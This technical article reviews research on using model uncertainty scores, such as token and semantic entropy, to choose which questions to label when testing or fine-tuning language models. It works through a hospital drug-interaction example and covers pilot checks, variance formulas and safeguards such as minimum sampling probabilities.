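Whether sampling in proportion to entropy helps can depend on the loss being estimated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its yes-or-no answers a probability of 99% and the other half 60%. The entropies are 0.056 and 0.673 nats, so an answer in the second group is 12 times as likely to be drawn. Compared with uniform sampling, this reduces the variance of the estimated error rate by 39% but makes the variance of the estimated average log loss 3.1 times as high. The log loss estimate gets worse because one in a hundred answers in the first group is wrong, with a loss of 4.6, and these answers are rarely drawn. Its variance would be lowest if answers in the second group were only 1.5 times as likely to be drawn.

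In this example, entropy suits the loss that Liu and colleagues used better than the loss it was derived from. Neither study ran the same models on the same questions with both one-token and written answers, keeping everything else fixed. That comparison would be needed to find out which difference is responsible.

The stratified method also hasn't been tested on free-form answers like the hospital's advice about drug interactions. Liu and colleagues reduced every answer to a letter or another fixed form, so they could group answers without an entailment model. Mistakes in grouping free-form answers would put some questions in the wrong stratum. The estimate would still be right on average, but the method would save less labeling.

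### Turning questions into true-or-false statements

*Generative Active Testing* recasts written tasks to resemble classification. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the model's second most likely option, has GPT-4o combine it with the question into a statement, and asks the model whether the statement is true. Every question then has the same two possible answers, which is meant to make uncertainty comparable between questions. The score for selecting questions is computed from the probabilities of "true" and "false", and LURE corrects the error estimate for the non-random selection.

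Two of the three test sets were medical. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.7, the conversion raised the AUROC of the uncertainty slightly, from 0.693 to 0.707 on questions about research abstracts and from 0.687 to 0.721 on medical licensing questions. Using the least likely option instead raised the AUROC to 0.863 on the licensing questions but lowered it to 0.347 on the abstract questions, much worse than chance.

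Plain entropy still failed as an acquisition score after the conversion. Averaged over the three sets with a geometric mean, its squared error was nearly twice that of random sampling. The best score was about 40% better than random sampling. For $K$ possible answers it is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\ln p_i$$

This score gives more weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident, although the paper says it gives them less. With two possible answers, the score is 0.69 when the model is evenly split and 2.31 when it assigns one answer a probability of 99%. Sampling in proportion to the score would favour the most confident answers, which could help if many of them are wrong, but the paper doesn't give that reason.

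The 40% gain is also uncertain because it comes from ten runs per test set and is the result for the best of nine scores. The method seems to estimate how often the model judges statements correctly, while the hospital wants to know how often the model's answers are correct. On the licensing questions, the model judged 64% of the statements correctly and answered 59% of the original questions correctly.

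One of the paper's side experiments supports the case against large weights. The researchers picked a cluster of similar questions at random and then drew a question from it by entropy. On the research abstracts, an unweighted average had less than a third of the squared error of the properly weighted estimate. The unweighted average is biased, but the weights varied so much that they added more error than the bias did.

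### Grouping questions by the model's internal states

Strata can also be based on the target model's activations. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups questions by activations taken from a middle layer just before the model starts to answer. This is based on the idea that the model handles similar questions in similar ways, and so tends to succeed or fail on them together. An algorithm chooses the number of clusters and divides the pool equally among them.

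The method labels two questions from each cluster and then picks a cluster for every further label. It chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_k}{T_k}\left(\hat{\sigma}_k + \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{T_k}}\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the cluster's size, $T_k$ is the number of labels it already has, and $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is the standard deviation of the results so far. This approximates Neyman allocation with spreads learned from the target's real results, so it doesn't need a surrogate. The second term in the bracket allows for the uncertainty in $\hat{\sigma}_k$, and $\beta$ depends on the budget.

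With 100 labels, $\beta$ is about 4.6, so after ten labels in a cluster the second term is 2.9, while the standard deviation of right-or-wrong results is at most about 0.5. The allocation is therefore nearly even at the hospital's budget. This may be why, in the paper's tests, replacing this step with random choice did less harm than removing other parts.

To get a representative sample of a cluster, the method picks the question that brings the distribution of the model's confidence among the labelled questions closest to that of the whole cluster. Overconfidence does less damage here than in LURE, because a confident error doesn't get a large weight. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the estimate isn't guaranteed to be right on average, because the choice within a cluster isn't random.

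Huang and colleagues also worried about narrow scores. On one set of questions, Llama 2's first-token confidences were all below 0.006, with a standard deviation of about 0.0008, while its confidences averaged over all tokens had a mean of 0.732 and a standard deviation of 0.076. So they choose whichever version of confidence is most spread out over ten bins. But the first-token values vary at least as much as the averages relative to their size, and multiplying every confidence by the same number wouldn't change which question brings the two distributions closest. If the averages work better, this is probably because they contain more information.

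The method had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations of models and tasks, with tasks including trivia, maths and programming. It was compared with five other methods but not with uniform sampling, so the results don't show whether it would reduce the number of examples the hospital has to label. It also needs the target model to have open weights and to answer every question in the pool.

### Correcting with a stronger model's answers

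The hospital can also improve the estimate after choosing the questions. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues have a strong model predict every label in the pool and calculate a proxy loss $\tilde{\ell}_i$ for each example, as if those predictions were correct. If $\tilde{R}$ is the average proxy loss, the true average loss is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_i - \lambda\left(\tilde{\ell}_i - \tilde{R}\right)\right]$$

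for any constant $\lambda$, because the subtracted terms add up to zero over the pool. They apply LURE's weights to the bracketed quantity in place of the raw loss.

Suppose the pharmacist finds 41 errors in a random sample of 100 questions. A stronger model disagrees with the target on 30% of the whole pool but on 36% of the sample, which suggests that the sample is harder than average. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is 41 − (36 − 30) = 35%.

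For a given way of choosing the sample, the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the variance, so 100 labels would give about the same precision as 200 without the correction. If the true and proxy losses vary by similar amounts, $\lambda = 1$ helps when the correlation is above 0.5, and the more cautious $\lambda = 0.5$ helps when it is above 0.25. If either value is fixed in advance, the estimate is still right on average, even if the stronger model is often wrong.

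On four prediction tasks with numerical data and two with images, this gave a lower median squared error than LURE. It also gave a lower one than uniform sampling, except on one image task, where $\lambda = 1$ only matched it. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues didn't test language models. The correction would help the hospital little if the stronger model made the same mistakes about drug interactions as the target.

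## Choosing training examples

If the hospital uses its 100 labels to train the model instead of testing it, the hospital needs to find questions that the model gets wrong. The model also has to learn something from the pharmacist's answers, ideally something that helps with the other 9,900 questions.

High entropy doesn't guarantee that labeling an example will help. The question may be too vague for any label to settle, or it may have many good answers. If a hospital asks the model for a drug that interacts with warfarin, the model might spread its probability over ten correct drugs. Training it on the one drug that a pharmacist happens to name would mostly take probability away from the other nine.

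### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, so more data can remove it. Irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the data, for example when a dose is missing or experts disagree. It remains no matter how many labels the hospital buys.

One way to separate the two is to train several versions of a model on the same data and compare their predictions. If version $\theta$ gives the answers probabilities $p_\theta$, then

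$$\underbrace{H\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H\left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\right) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(p_\theta)\right]}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(p_\theta)\right]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The irreducible part is the average entropy within each version. The reducible part, which measures how much the versions disagree, is the same mutual information that Kossen and colleagues compared with plain entropy.

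Suppose two versions of a model answer two yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a new antibiotic is safe with warfarin, one version gives "yes" a probability of 95% and the other gives it 5%. When asked the grapefruit question, which doesn't state a dose, both give "yes" 50%. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats for each question, but 0.495 nats of it is reducible for the antibiotic and none is for the grapefruit. A hospital with only one version would see an entropy of 0.199 nats for the antibiotic and 0.693 for the grapefruit, so it would pay to label the vague grapefruit question first. Token-level entropy has this problem because it comes from a single model.

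*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the distinction matters for preference labels, where people pick the better of two summaries. Labellers typically agree on such data only 60% to 75% of the time. If two labellers agree 70% of the time and every pair of summaries is equally divisive, each labeller picks the more popular summary about 82% of the time. The irreducible uncertainty is then 0.48 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

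The researchers trained several small networks to predict people's choices, using features from a 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed weights. Their selection method did much worse when it used total uncertainty instead of reducible uncertainty.

Reducible uncertainty wasn't enough by itself either. On summaries of Reddit posts, choosing examples by it did no better than choosing at random, largely because the batches repeated posts. Only about 70% of the posts in each batch of 320 were distinct, and the first batch included some posts more than ten times.

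Melo and colleagues fixed this with a method called BAL-PM, which picks the pair of summaries with the highest value of

$$\hat{U}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\,\hat{H}(X \cup \{x\})$$

where $\hat{U}$ is the reducible uncertainty about which of summaries $y_1$ and $y_2$ people prefer, $X$ is the set of posts already chosen, and $\beta$ is a constant. The second term estimates how widely the chosen posts would be spread if post $x$ joined them, so it favours posts unlike the earlier choices. The method updates this term after every pick, so it avoids duplicates even within a batch.

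BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training pool. The saving on Reddit posts was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. These are good results, but they come from experiments with thousands of labels, and they measure how well the networks predict people's choices. Melo and colleagues did not train an assistant on those predictions.

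A model's uncertainty about a question can be a poor reason to label it for training, even when more data would remove that uncertainty entirely. If the model knows nothing about one rare drug, a pharmacist's answer will fill that gap but may teach the model nothing about other drugs.

### Early results with language models

Results were mixed even for BERT-type models, which are much smaller than today's chat models and mostly sort text into categories. *ActiveLLM*, by Bayer, Lutz and Reuter, lists seven results in which the same model chose the examples and was then trained on them. Three were mixed, and the other four showed gains over random choice that ranged from small to significant.

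Muldrew and colleagues applied predictive entropy to preference training in 2024. They used two models with about 0.8 billion parameters, one to complete film reviews and the other to summarise Reddit posts. In each round they picked 128 pairs of answers, GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair, and they retrained the model with DPO.

They tried entropy by itself and together with a second score, the reward margin. DPO gives every answer an implicit reward,

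$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

which measures how much training has raised the answer's probability. The reward margin is the gap between the rewards of the two answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, averaged over nine runs. The comparison was with the untrained model's answers for reviews and with human-written summaries for posts.

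| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Reward margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews, 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Choosing examples by entropy alone always gave results within 0.02 of random choice, with standard errors of around 0.01. Most of the gain came from the reward margin, and Muldrew and colleagues recommended using it without entropy.

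The margin helps because of how DPO weights each pair. A pair with a margin of 3 gets a weight of 0.95 if the model ranked the two answers wrongly, but only 0.05 if it ranked them correctly. A pair with no margin gets 0.5. Choosing large margins therefore finds very useful pairs when the model is often confidently wrong, and nearly useless ones when it is usually right. Choosing by margin also can't help with the first batch, because all the implicit rewards are zero before training.

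Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *STAR* that entropy failed even on tasks with one right answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. In each round they added the examples with the highest summed token entropy, up to 5,000 examples for maths and yes-or-no questions and 2,000 for multiple choice. The table shows the area under each learning curve, which is roughly the accuracy averaged over all label budgets.

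| Selection | Maths word problems | Yes or no | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.37 | 60.46 | 63.44 |
| Summed entropy | 27.16 | 60.65 | 63.36 |
| Summed entropy, mixed with the original model's | 27.68 | 61.01 | 64.51 |
| Full STAR method | 28.83 | 61.91 | 66.17 |

Choosing examples by summed entropy was essentially no better than choosing them at random on any of the tasks. Choosing by uncertainty beat random choice on the multiple-choice task when the researchers trained all the weights, so they looked for something in LoRA that could explain the earlier failure.

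The researchers suggested two reasons why entropy may be a poor guide to which examples to label. First, the trained model was much more confident in its wrong yes-or-no answers than the untrained model was in its own wrong answers. Second, entropy changed drastically in the first round of training. Among the 1,000 questions with the highest initial entropy, entropy before that round was almost uncorrelated with entropy after it, although restricting the comparison to the highest scores would weaken the correlation anyway.

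STAR addresses the second problem by mixing the original model's entropy with the trained model's, reducing the original's share each round. To reduce overconfidence, it adds weight decay, which keeps the new weights small, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. STAR can also average the entropy over several runs with dropout on.

The mixing step changes only which examples are chosen, and it beat random choice by 0.3 to 1.1 points. Dropout and weight decay also change how the model learns, and Zhang and colleagues report no results for random choice with those changes. Some of the full method's larger gain may therefore come from better training rather than better selection. They describe their explanation for the failure as speculation based on simple experiments.

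### Two recent results that disagree

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* that a score closely related to entropy works well. They trained four instruction-tuned "student" models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on a different task: grade-school maths, competition maths, logic puzzles and the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24.

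In each round, the student model answered every question in a pool. The researchers scored each answer by its average negative log-probability per token and took the 1,000 questions whose answers scored highest. A stronger "teacher" model then wrote a new question and a worked answer based on each one. The student started over and trained on all the new examples collected so far.

The best selection method on each task needed 25% to 50% fewer examples than random choice to do equally well. Choosing examples by the student's uncertainty worked best overall, and it took much less compute than having the teacher judge the student's answers. On the logic puzzles, though, choosing answers that a separate reward model rated poorly did slightly better.

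Choosing the questions that the student model got wrong didn't reliably help. It did about as well as choosing by uncertainty on competition maths and the Game of 24, but clearly worse than choosing at random on grade-school maths.

Kessler and colleagues also tested BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and different from one another. For each example, BADGE treats the model's own answer as correct and calculates the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training on the example would make to the model's last layer. The gradient is larger when the model is less certain. With two possible answers, its size is proportional to 0.14 if the model gives its answer a probability of 90%, and to 0.71 if it gives 50%. BADGE then picks a batch of examples with large gradients that point in different directions. In their tests, it did little better than random choice.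 The researchers suspect that the teacher's rewriting already adds noise, and that seeking diversity makes this worse.

Sampling by score also failed. It selected examples with almost the same mix of scores as random choice, while taking the top 1,000 worked well. This is probably because the researchers used softmax sampling, which makes each example's chance of selection proportional to the exponential of its score. A question with a score of 0.3 nats is then only $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0.1 nats. If the chance were proportional to the score itself, it would be 3 times as likely. The result is therefore better evidence about softmax sampling than about sampling by score in general.

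*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result from applying the method of Muldrew and colleagues to newer models. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. Each model first learned from example answers and then went through DPO, during which it wrote several answers per prompt. The researchers chose the prompts with the highest predictive entropy and then the pairs of answers with the largest reward margin. Automatic judges, ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5, provided the labels.

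The paper reports results for 27 combinations of model, judge and dataset, with three runs per method in each combination. Random choice had a higher win rate than active selection against the pre-DPO model in 17 of them. In the three that used GPT-5 models as judges for Qwen2.5 7B, random choice won 53% to 58% of comparisons and active selection won 49% to 52%.

Win rates can be misleading. In one run, Gemma 2B eventually answered every prompt with an empty string, yet its win rate according to the judge was above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

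Active selection did best at preserving benchmark accuracy. When Gemma 2B was trained to be harmless, random choice lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Results varied so much between runs that these averages probably reflect collapses in one or two of the three runs. Active selection didn't always prevent such collapses. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six with random choice and in three with active selection. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

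Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round against 9, including writing the answers, scoring them and updating the model. That difference matters when an automatic judge provides labels almost for free, but three extra minutes of computing per round would matter little to a hospital paying a pharmacist to label examples.

### Why the results might differ

The table sets these two results beside three older or related ones. For Muldrew and colleagues, it covers entropy without the reward margin.

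| Study | Score | Divided by length | Training task | Better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Predictive entropy | No | Reviews, summaries | Hardly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Summed token entropy | No | Maths, yes-or-no, multiple choice | No |
| Flores and colleagues | Average token entropy | Yes | Translation | No |
| Kessler and colleagues | Average negative log-probability | Yes | Maths, logic | Yes |
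| Oh and colleagues | Predictive entropy, then reward margin | No | Harmlessness, helpfulness, instructions | No |

One possible explanation is answer length. Oh and colleagues' entropy formula sums log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, so it favours prompts with long answers. The reward margin can also grow with length, because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens too.

This is conjecture, because none of these studies compared sums with averages in the same experiment. It also can't explain every failure. Flores and colleagues divided by length and still saw no clear gain, and Zhang and colleagues saw none on yes-or-no questions, where length hardly varies.

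Another difference is that Kessler and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program or another model can check. A request for helpful advice has many good answers, so high entropy may only mean that the model could give several of them. This fits the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, and Melo and colleagues' test supports it indirectly, since total uncertainty did badly on noisy preference labels. But nobody has compared the two kinds of task with everything else fixed.

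Choosing examples by entropy can fail even when each question has a single right answer. Zhang and colleagues and Kessler and colleagues both trained 7-billion-parameter models on the same set of grade-school maths problems, but only Kessler and colleagues saw a gain. Both used LoRA, so LoRA alone can't explain the failure. The studies differed in the score, the model and the source of the training answers, and any of these could explain the different results.

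The reward margin may also have hurt results in the newer preference experiments. Muldrew and colleagues tested the two steps separately and found that the margin was the useful one. Oh and colleagues tested only the combination, so their results can't show which step failed. A model that already ranks most answers correctly would gain little from examples with large margins, but Oh and colleagues didn't measure how often their models ranked answers correctly.

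Oh and colleagues favour the hypothesis that modern models have learned so much in pretraining that preference training only needs to adjust their style, so almost any sample of their answers will do. The win rates of 53% to 58% for Qwen2.5 7B suggest that there was little improvement for selection to speed up. But Qwen3 1.7B had plenty of room to improve on harmlessness. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it reached a win rate of 85% with random choice and only 66% with active selection.

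The other studies don't support this hypothesis very well. Muldrew and colleagues used small models with much less knowledge, yet selecting examples by entropy alone hardly improved them. Kessler and colleagues used student models at least as capable as most of the newer preference models, and selecting examples did improve them.

The teacher may matter more than any of this, because Kessler and colleagues never trained on the questions they selected. The teacher replaced each one with a new question and answered it, so a confusing question could still lead to a clear example. The uncertainty of an individual question only weakly predicted the uncertainty of its replacement, although sets of uncertain questions did produce sets of uncertain replacements. The hospital would instead train on the pharmacist's answer to the original question, even if it was badly worded.

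### Training on questions with high semantic entropy

If differences in wording are what make token-level entropy misleading, semantic entropy should be a better guide. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *KA2L* to choose training questions for nine open models. They trained a semantic entropy probe on a sample of questions, then used it to sort a larger pool into "unknown" questions, which had high semantic entropy, and "known" questions, which did not. For example, they asked a model who holds the record for most knockouts in boxing. None of its ten answers was the right one, Archie Moore, and they named Rocky Marciano, Joe Louis, George Foreman and others, so the question counted as unknown.

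Each model had its own pool of 5,000 unknown and 5,000 known questions. Models trained on only the unknown questions scored within 1.5 points of those trained on all 10,000, in all 27 combinations of model and dataset. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's words match the reference answer.

The table shows this score for Llama 3.1 8B after training on 5,000 questions chosen in different ways. BADGE here is a simplified version that multiplies entropy by the squared distance from questions already chosen.

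| Training questions | Search-engine questions | Medical exam | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5,000 | 38.53 | 26.67 | 45.25 |
| Highest next-token entropy | 37.91 | 26.66 | 46.25 |
| BADGE, simplified | 38.70 | 26.76 | 45.50 |
| High semantic entropy ("unknown") | 44.96 | 29.96 | 49.23 |
| All 10,000 | 45.18 | 30.14 | 49.76 |

With 5,000 labels, choosing examples by semantic entropy clearly worked best on all three datasets, including the medical one, which is the most similar to the hospital's. Next-token entropy beat random choice only on trivia. But Yin and colleagues calculated it at the answer's first token, where a chat model may be choosing between stock openings, so token-averaged entropy might have done better.

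There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The scores partly measure format. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.34 on the medical questions, probably because it wrote long answers where the reference was a few words. Some gains are also surprisingly large. On the search-engine questions, adding 5,000 known questions to the 5,000 unknown ones raised the score by 0.2 points, but adding another 5,000 unknown ones raised it by 13.9. Learning several thousand separate facts shouldn't normally help that much with other facts. The paper doesn't describe the test questions, so we can't rule out that some overlapped with the training data.

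Yin and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy can't fully separate a model's gaps in knowledge from ambiguity in the question. They reduced this problem by using only factual questions.

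## Checking a score before spending the labelling budget

The hospital should first run the checks that need no labels, since these can reveal some faults in a score. It should then run a pilot, in which the pharmacist labels a random sample of questions to test the score. A pilot of 100 questions would use the hospital's whole original budget, so suppose it now has the money for 400 labels. If it could afford only 100, it would do better to skip the pilot and, after the label-free checks, sample uniformly or within strata.

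### Checks that need no labels

The hospital should start by plotting all 10,000 scores and counting ties and values near zero. If it plans to use proportional sampling, it can also calculate each question's weight in advance by dividing the average score by the question's own score, which gives a rough figure. A question that scores a twentieth of the average has a weight of 20, so an error on it would add 5 percentage points to an estimate from 400 labels. Weights above about 10 are a warning sign. A very narrow range of scores is also a problem. If the score at the 90th percentile is only 1.1 times the score at the 10th, proportional sampling will be little better than uniform sampling.

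A large group of zeros usually means the score comes from a few sampled answers. Treating those questions as safe would be a mistake. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions where all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Their results imply the shared answer was wrong 14% of the time for an ERNIE model on trivia and 44% of the time for Qwen3 8B on a set of Chinese questions. They broke the ties using the raw scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. This gave an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 within the tied group, which is weak but better than the 0.5 of a tie. The method requires an open-weight model.

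The next check is whether high entropy comes from wording. The hospital takes 25 questions from the top tenth of the scores and 25 from the bottom half, has the model answer each one ten times, and counts the questions whose ten answers all have the same meaning. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. If most of the high-entropy questions get ten answers with the same meaning, rewording probably accounts for much of their entropy, and semantic entropy may be worth the extra computation. If such questions are equally common in both groups, the score hardly measures doubt about meaning. With groups this small, only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more is clear.

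The hospital should then plot the scores against answer length, because dividing a score by length doesn't remove the effect of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that when Llama 3.1 8B translated, summarised and solved maths problems, its token-averaged entropy tended to fall as its answers got longer. They correct for this by fitting a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then using the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

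Suppose the line predicts 0.30 nats for a 20-token answer and 0.10 for a 120-token one. A 20-token answer with 0.28 nats is then 0.02 below its prediction, and a 120-token answer with 0.20 nats is 0.10 above, so the longer answer now ranks higher. Because these differences can be negative, they work for top-k selection or stratified sampling but not for proportional sampling.

Length can also reflect real difficulty. In the maths problems, longer solutions were more often wrong, so Vashurin and colleagues fitted a second line, for quality against length, and added that trend back to the score. This step needs labels, so the hospital would have to wait for the pilot.

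If a surrogate supplies the scores, the hospital should also run the target on a few hundred questions and compare the two models' entropies. Liu and colleagues found a substantial number of questions where the surrogate's and target's confidence differed sharply. The hospital should worry about questions where the surrogate has almost no entropy and the target has a lot, because errors on them would get large weights. Close agreement doesn't prove the scores are safe, though, since two similar models can make the same confident mistakes.

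### What a pilot of 100 labels can show

The pharmacist now labels 100 questions chosen uniformly at random. The hospital marks the target's answers and calculates the score's AUROC. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error. For an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers, it is

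$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w n_r}}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

If the pilot has 20 errors and 80 correct answers and the AUROC is 0.70, then $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.210 + 0.921 + 6.831}{1600}} = 0.071$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. With 35 errors, as the hospital would expect from its own pool, the standard error is 0.057.

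A pilot with 20 errors is precise enough to identify a useless score. A score with a true AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, would reach a measured AUROC of 0.62 in only about one such pilot in twenty, while a score with a true AUROC of 0.70 would reach it 87% of the time.

A test on 100 questions is not precise enough to choose between two decent scores. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of telling an area under the curve of 0.70 from one of 0.75 requires 652 wrong and 652 right answers for each score. Telling 0.70 from 0.80 requires 158 of each. Those figures assume a separate sample for each score. The hospital would test both scores on the same 100 questions, and *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to use the correlation between the results to make the test more sensitive. But with a correlation of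 0.5, the standard error of the difference would only fall from 0.10 to 0.07, which is still more than the 0.05 difference between 0.70 and 0.75.

The hospital should compare the score with something much simpler to compute, such as the length of the question or the number of drugs it names. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) used semantic entropy to decide which questions a small model should pass to a larger one. Entropy seemed to work well on made-up arithmetic problems, but a rule based on the number of digits and operations did equally well without running a model. On the same problems, the model's token-level confidence was worse than chance in four separate measurements. If a simple rule matches entropy in the pilot, the hospital can use the rule to choose its questions.

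The way the hospital marks answers can also distort the AUROC. According to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), some automatic measures of correctness give short answers higher marks, and many uncertainty scores depend on length too. A score can then seem to predict errors only because the score and the marks both depend on length. It is safer for the pharmacist to mark the pilot by hand.

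### Looking for confident errors

A good AUROC can hide a few errors with very low scores, so the hospital should list the pilot's wrong answers from the lowest score up. For proportional sampling, it can then average the weights that these errors would have had. If the true error rate is $R$ and the average weight over all the errors in the pool is $\bar{w}$, the variance with $M$ labels is about

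$$\frac{R\bar{w} - R^2}{M}$$

Proportional sampling beats uniform sampling only if $\bar{w}$ is below 1.

In the earlier pool, where 180 errors scored 3, 20 confident errors scored 0.05 and correct answers scored 1, $\bar{w}$ is 3.1. A pilot containing 20 errors would estimate it at 0.45 if it included none of the confident errors, but at about 1.8 if it included just one. A random sample of 100 examples has almost a 90% chance of including at least one, compared with only 7% for a sample drawn in proportion to score, which is a strong reason to make the pilot random.

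A pilot that finds no confident errors is only weak evidence that the pool has few of them. If 3% of the pool were confident errors, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about 5% of the time. In that example, 2% was enough to ruin the estimate.

Entropy scores are especially risky on subjects where models often repeat common misconceptions confidently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The hospital is likely to have the same problem if its pool includes popular myths about medicines.

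The correlation between the scores and the target's losses is a less reliable warning. In the film-review test by Berrada and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate failed badly with a correlation of 0.29, while the 7-billion-parameter one worked with a correlation of 0.22. Correlation can reveal an uninformative score, but it barely changes with a few confident errors.

### Safeguards for the remaining labels

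The simplest protection is a minimum selection probability, which can be higher than the one Berrada and colleagues used, a tenth of the uniform probability. In the example with 20 confident errors, a minimum of half the uniform probability would cut the variance from 0.577/M to 0.082/M, about half the variance of uniform sampling. The same minimum would change nothing in the example where all the errors scored 3 and everything else scored 1, because every question's selection probability is already above it. A minimum reduces efficiency more when most of the pool scores near zero, because many labels then go to questions that the model probably got right.

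*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) also recommends drawing a fixed share of the labels uniformly. Li and colleagues got better results on survey data by raising the sampling probabilities to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls them closer together. With a power of one half, a hundredfold difference between two questions becomes tenfold. But a score of zero stays at zero, so the hospital would still need a minimum.

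Li and colleagues choose the power using an initial batch of labels, which counts towards the budget. They tested this on three text-labelling tasks, including spotting misinformation in headlines, using GPT-4o's stated confidence scores. Sampling in direct proportion to the model's uncertainty often gave very noisy estimates. Their adjusted version was essentially never worse than uniform sampling.

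*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) fits a smooth curve that turns uncertainty into the probability of labelling an example. With the help of a model's predicted labels, chest X-ray labels chosen this way were worth nearly three times as many chosen at random. A pilot with 20 or 35 errors is probably too small to fit such a curve well.

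If the pilot turns up even one confident error, the hospital should use strata instead of individual weights.

The hospital should keep the pilot labels, but it can't simply average them with the later ones, which come mostly from high-scoring questions.

With LURE, the hospital can treat the pilot as the first 100 draws, each with a weight of 1. It can use the pilot's results to change the scores for later draws, but it has to fix the total number of labels in advance, because the weights in Farquhar and colleagues' formula depend on that total. This means it can't stop early, even if the estimate looks settled.

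If the hospital uses strata, it can make one estimate from the pilot and another from the later labels. It adds the pilot's known results to the second estimate so that both cover the whole pool, then averages the two with weights fixed in advance, such as 1 to 3.

### Judging the run afterwards

The hospital will run the test only once, so it can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues approximate this variation with a bootstrap. They multiply each loss by its LURE weight, then randomly draw as many weighted losses as there are labels, with replacement, and average them. They repeat the draw 1,000 times and use the variance of the averages to estimate the test's squared error. For a simple average, dividing the standard deviation of the weighted losses by the square root of the number of labels gives almost the same standard error as the bootstrap.

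The paper also gives 95% intervals for the estimated squared error. It reports in one place that these contained the true value 88% of the time, and in another that coverage was around 94% for most runs with at least 100 labels. With fewer labels, the estimates were much less accurate. The method isn't guaranteed to converge on the right answer, because it treats the weighted losses as independent even though each draw depends on the earlier ones.

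A more practical weakness is that a bootstrap can't include errors that the sample missed. In the example with 20 confident errors, it would usually give about 2.2 points instead of 7.6.

A high bootstrap standard error is more informative than a low one. For example, if the estimated error rate is 20%, uniform sampling with 400 labels would have a standard error of 2.0 points. A bootstrap standard error of 3 points would suggest that using the score had made the estimate worse.

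If the labels are for training, a model trained on examples chosen by the score should be compared with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. The hospital could use 150 of its remaining labels for each model and test both on the pilot questions, as long as it kept those questions out of training. Even then, if exactly one of the two models was right on 20 of the 100 pilot questions, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of up to 4.5 percentage points.

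Results can also change a lot between training runs. In one comparison by Oh and colleagues, the change in benchmark accuracy after random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 points over three runs. The hospital should train each model several times. It should also give the two methods equal computing time, since active selection took about 20 times as long in that study. The time saved by random selection could go to extra training runs or a wider search for good settings.

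### When the labels are wrong

A run can fail even when the score is good. Berrada and colleagues' method failed on film reviews from SST-2, a standard dataset, largely because of wrong labels. The model gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7% in each of the 45 reviews with the highest loss, and 75% of these reviews were mislabelled. Removing those 45 reduced the problem, but solving it required removing all 136 high-loss reviews, about 91 of which had wrong labels.

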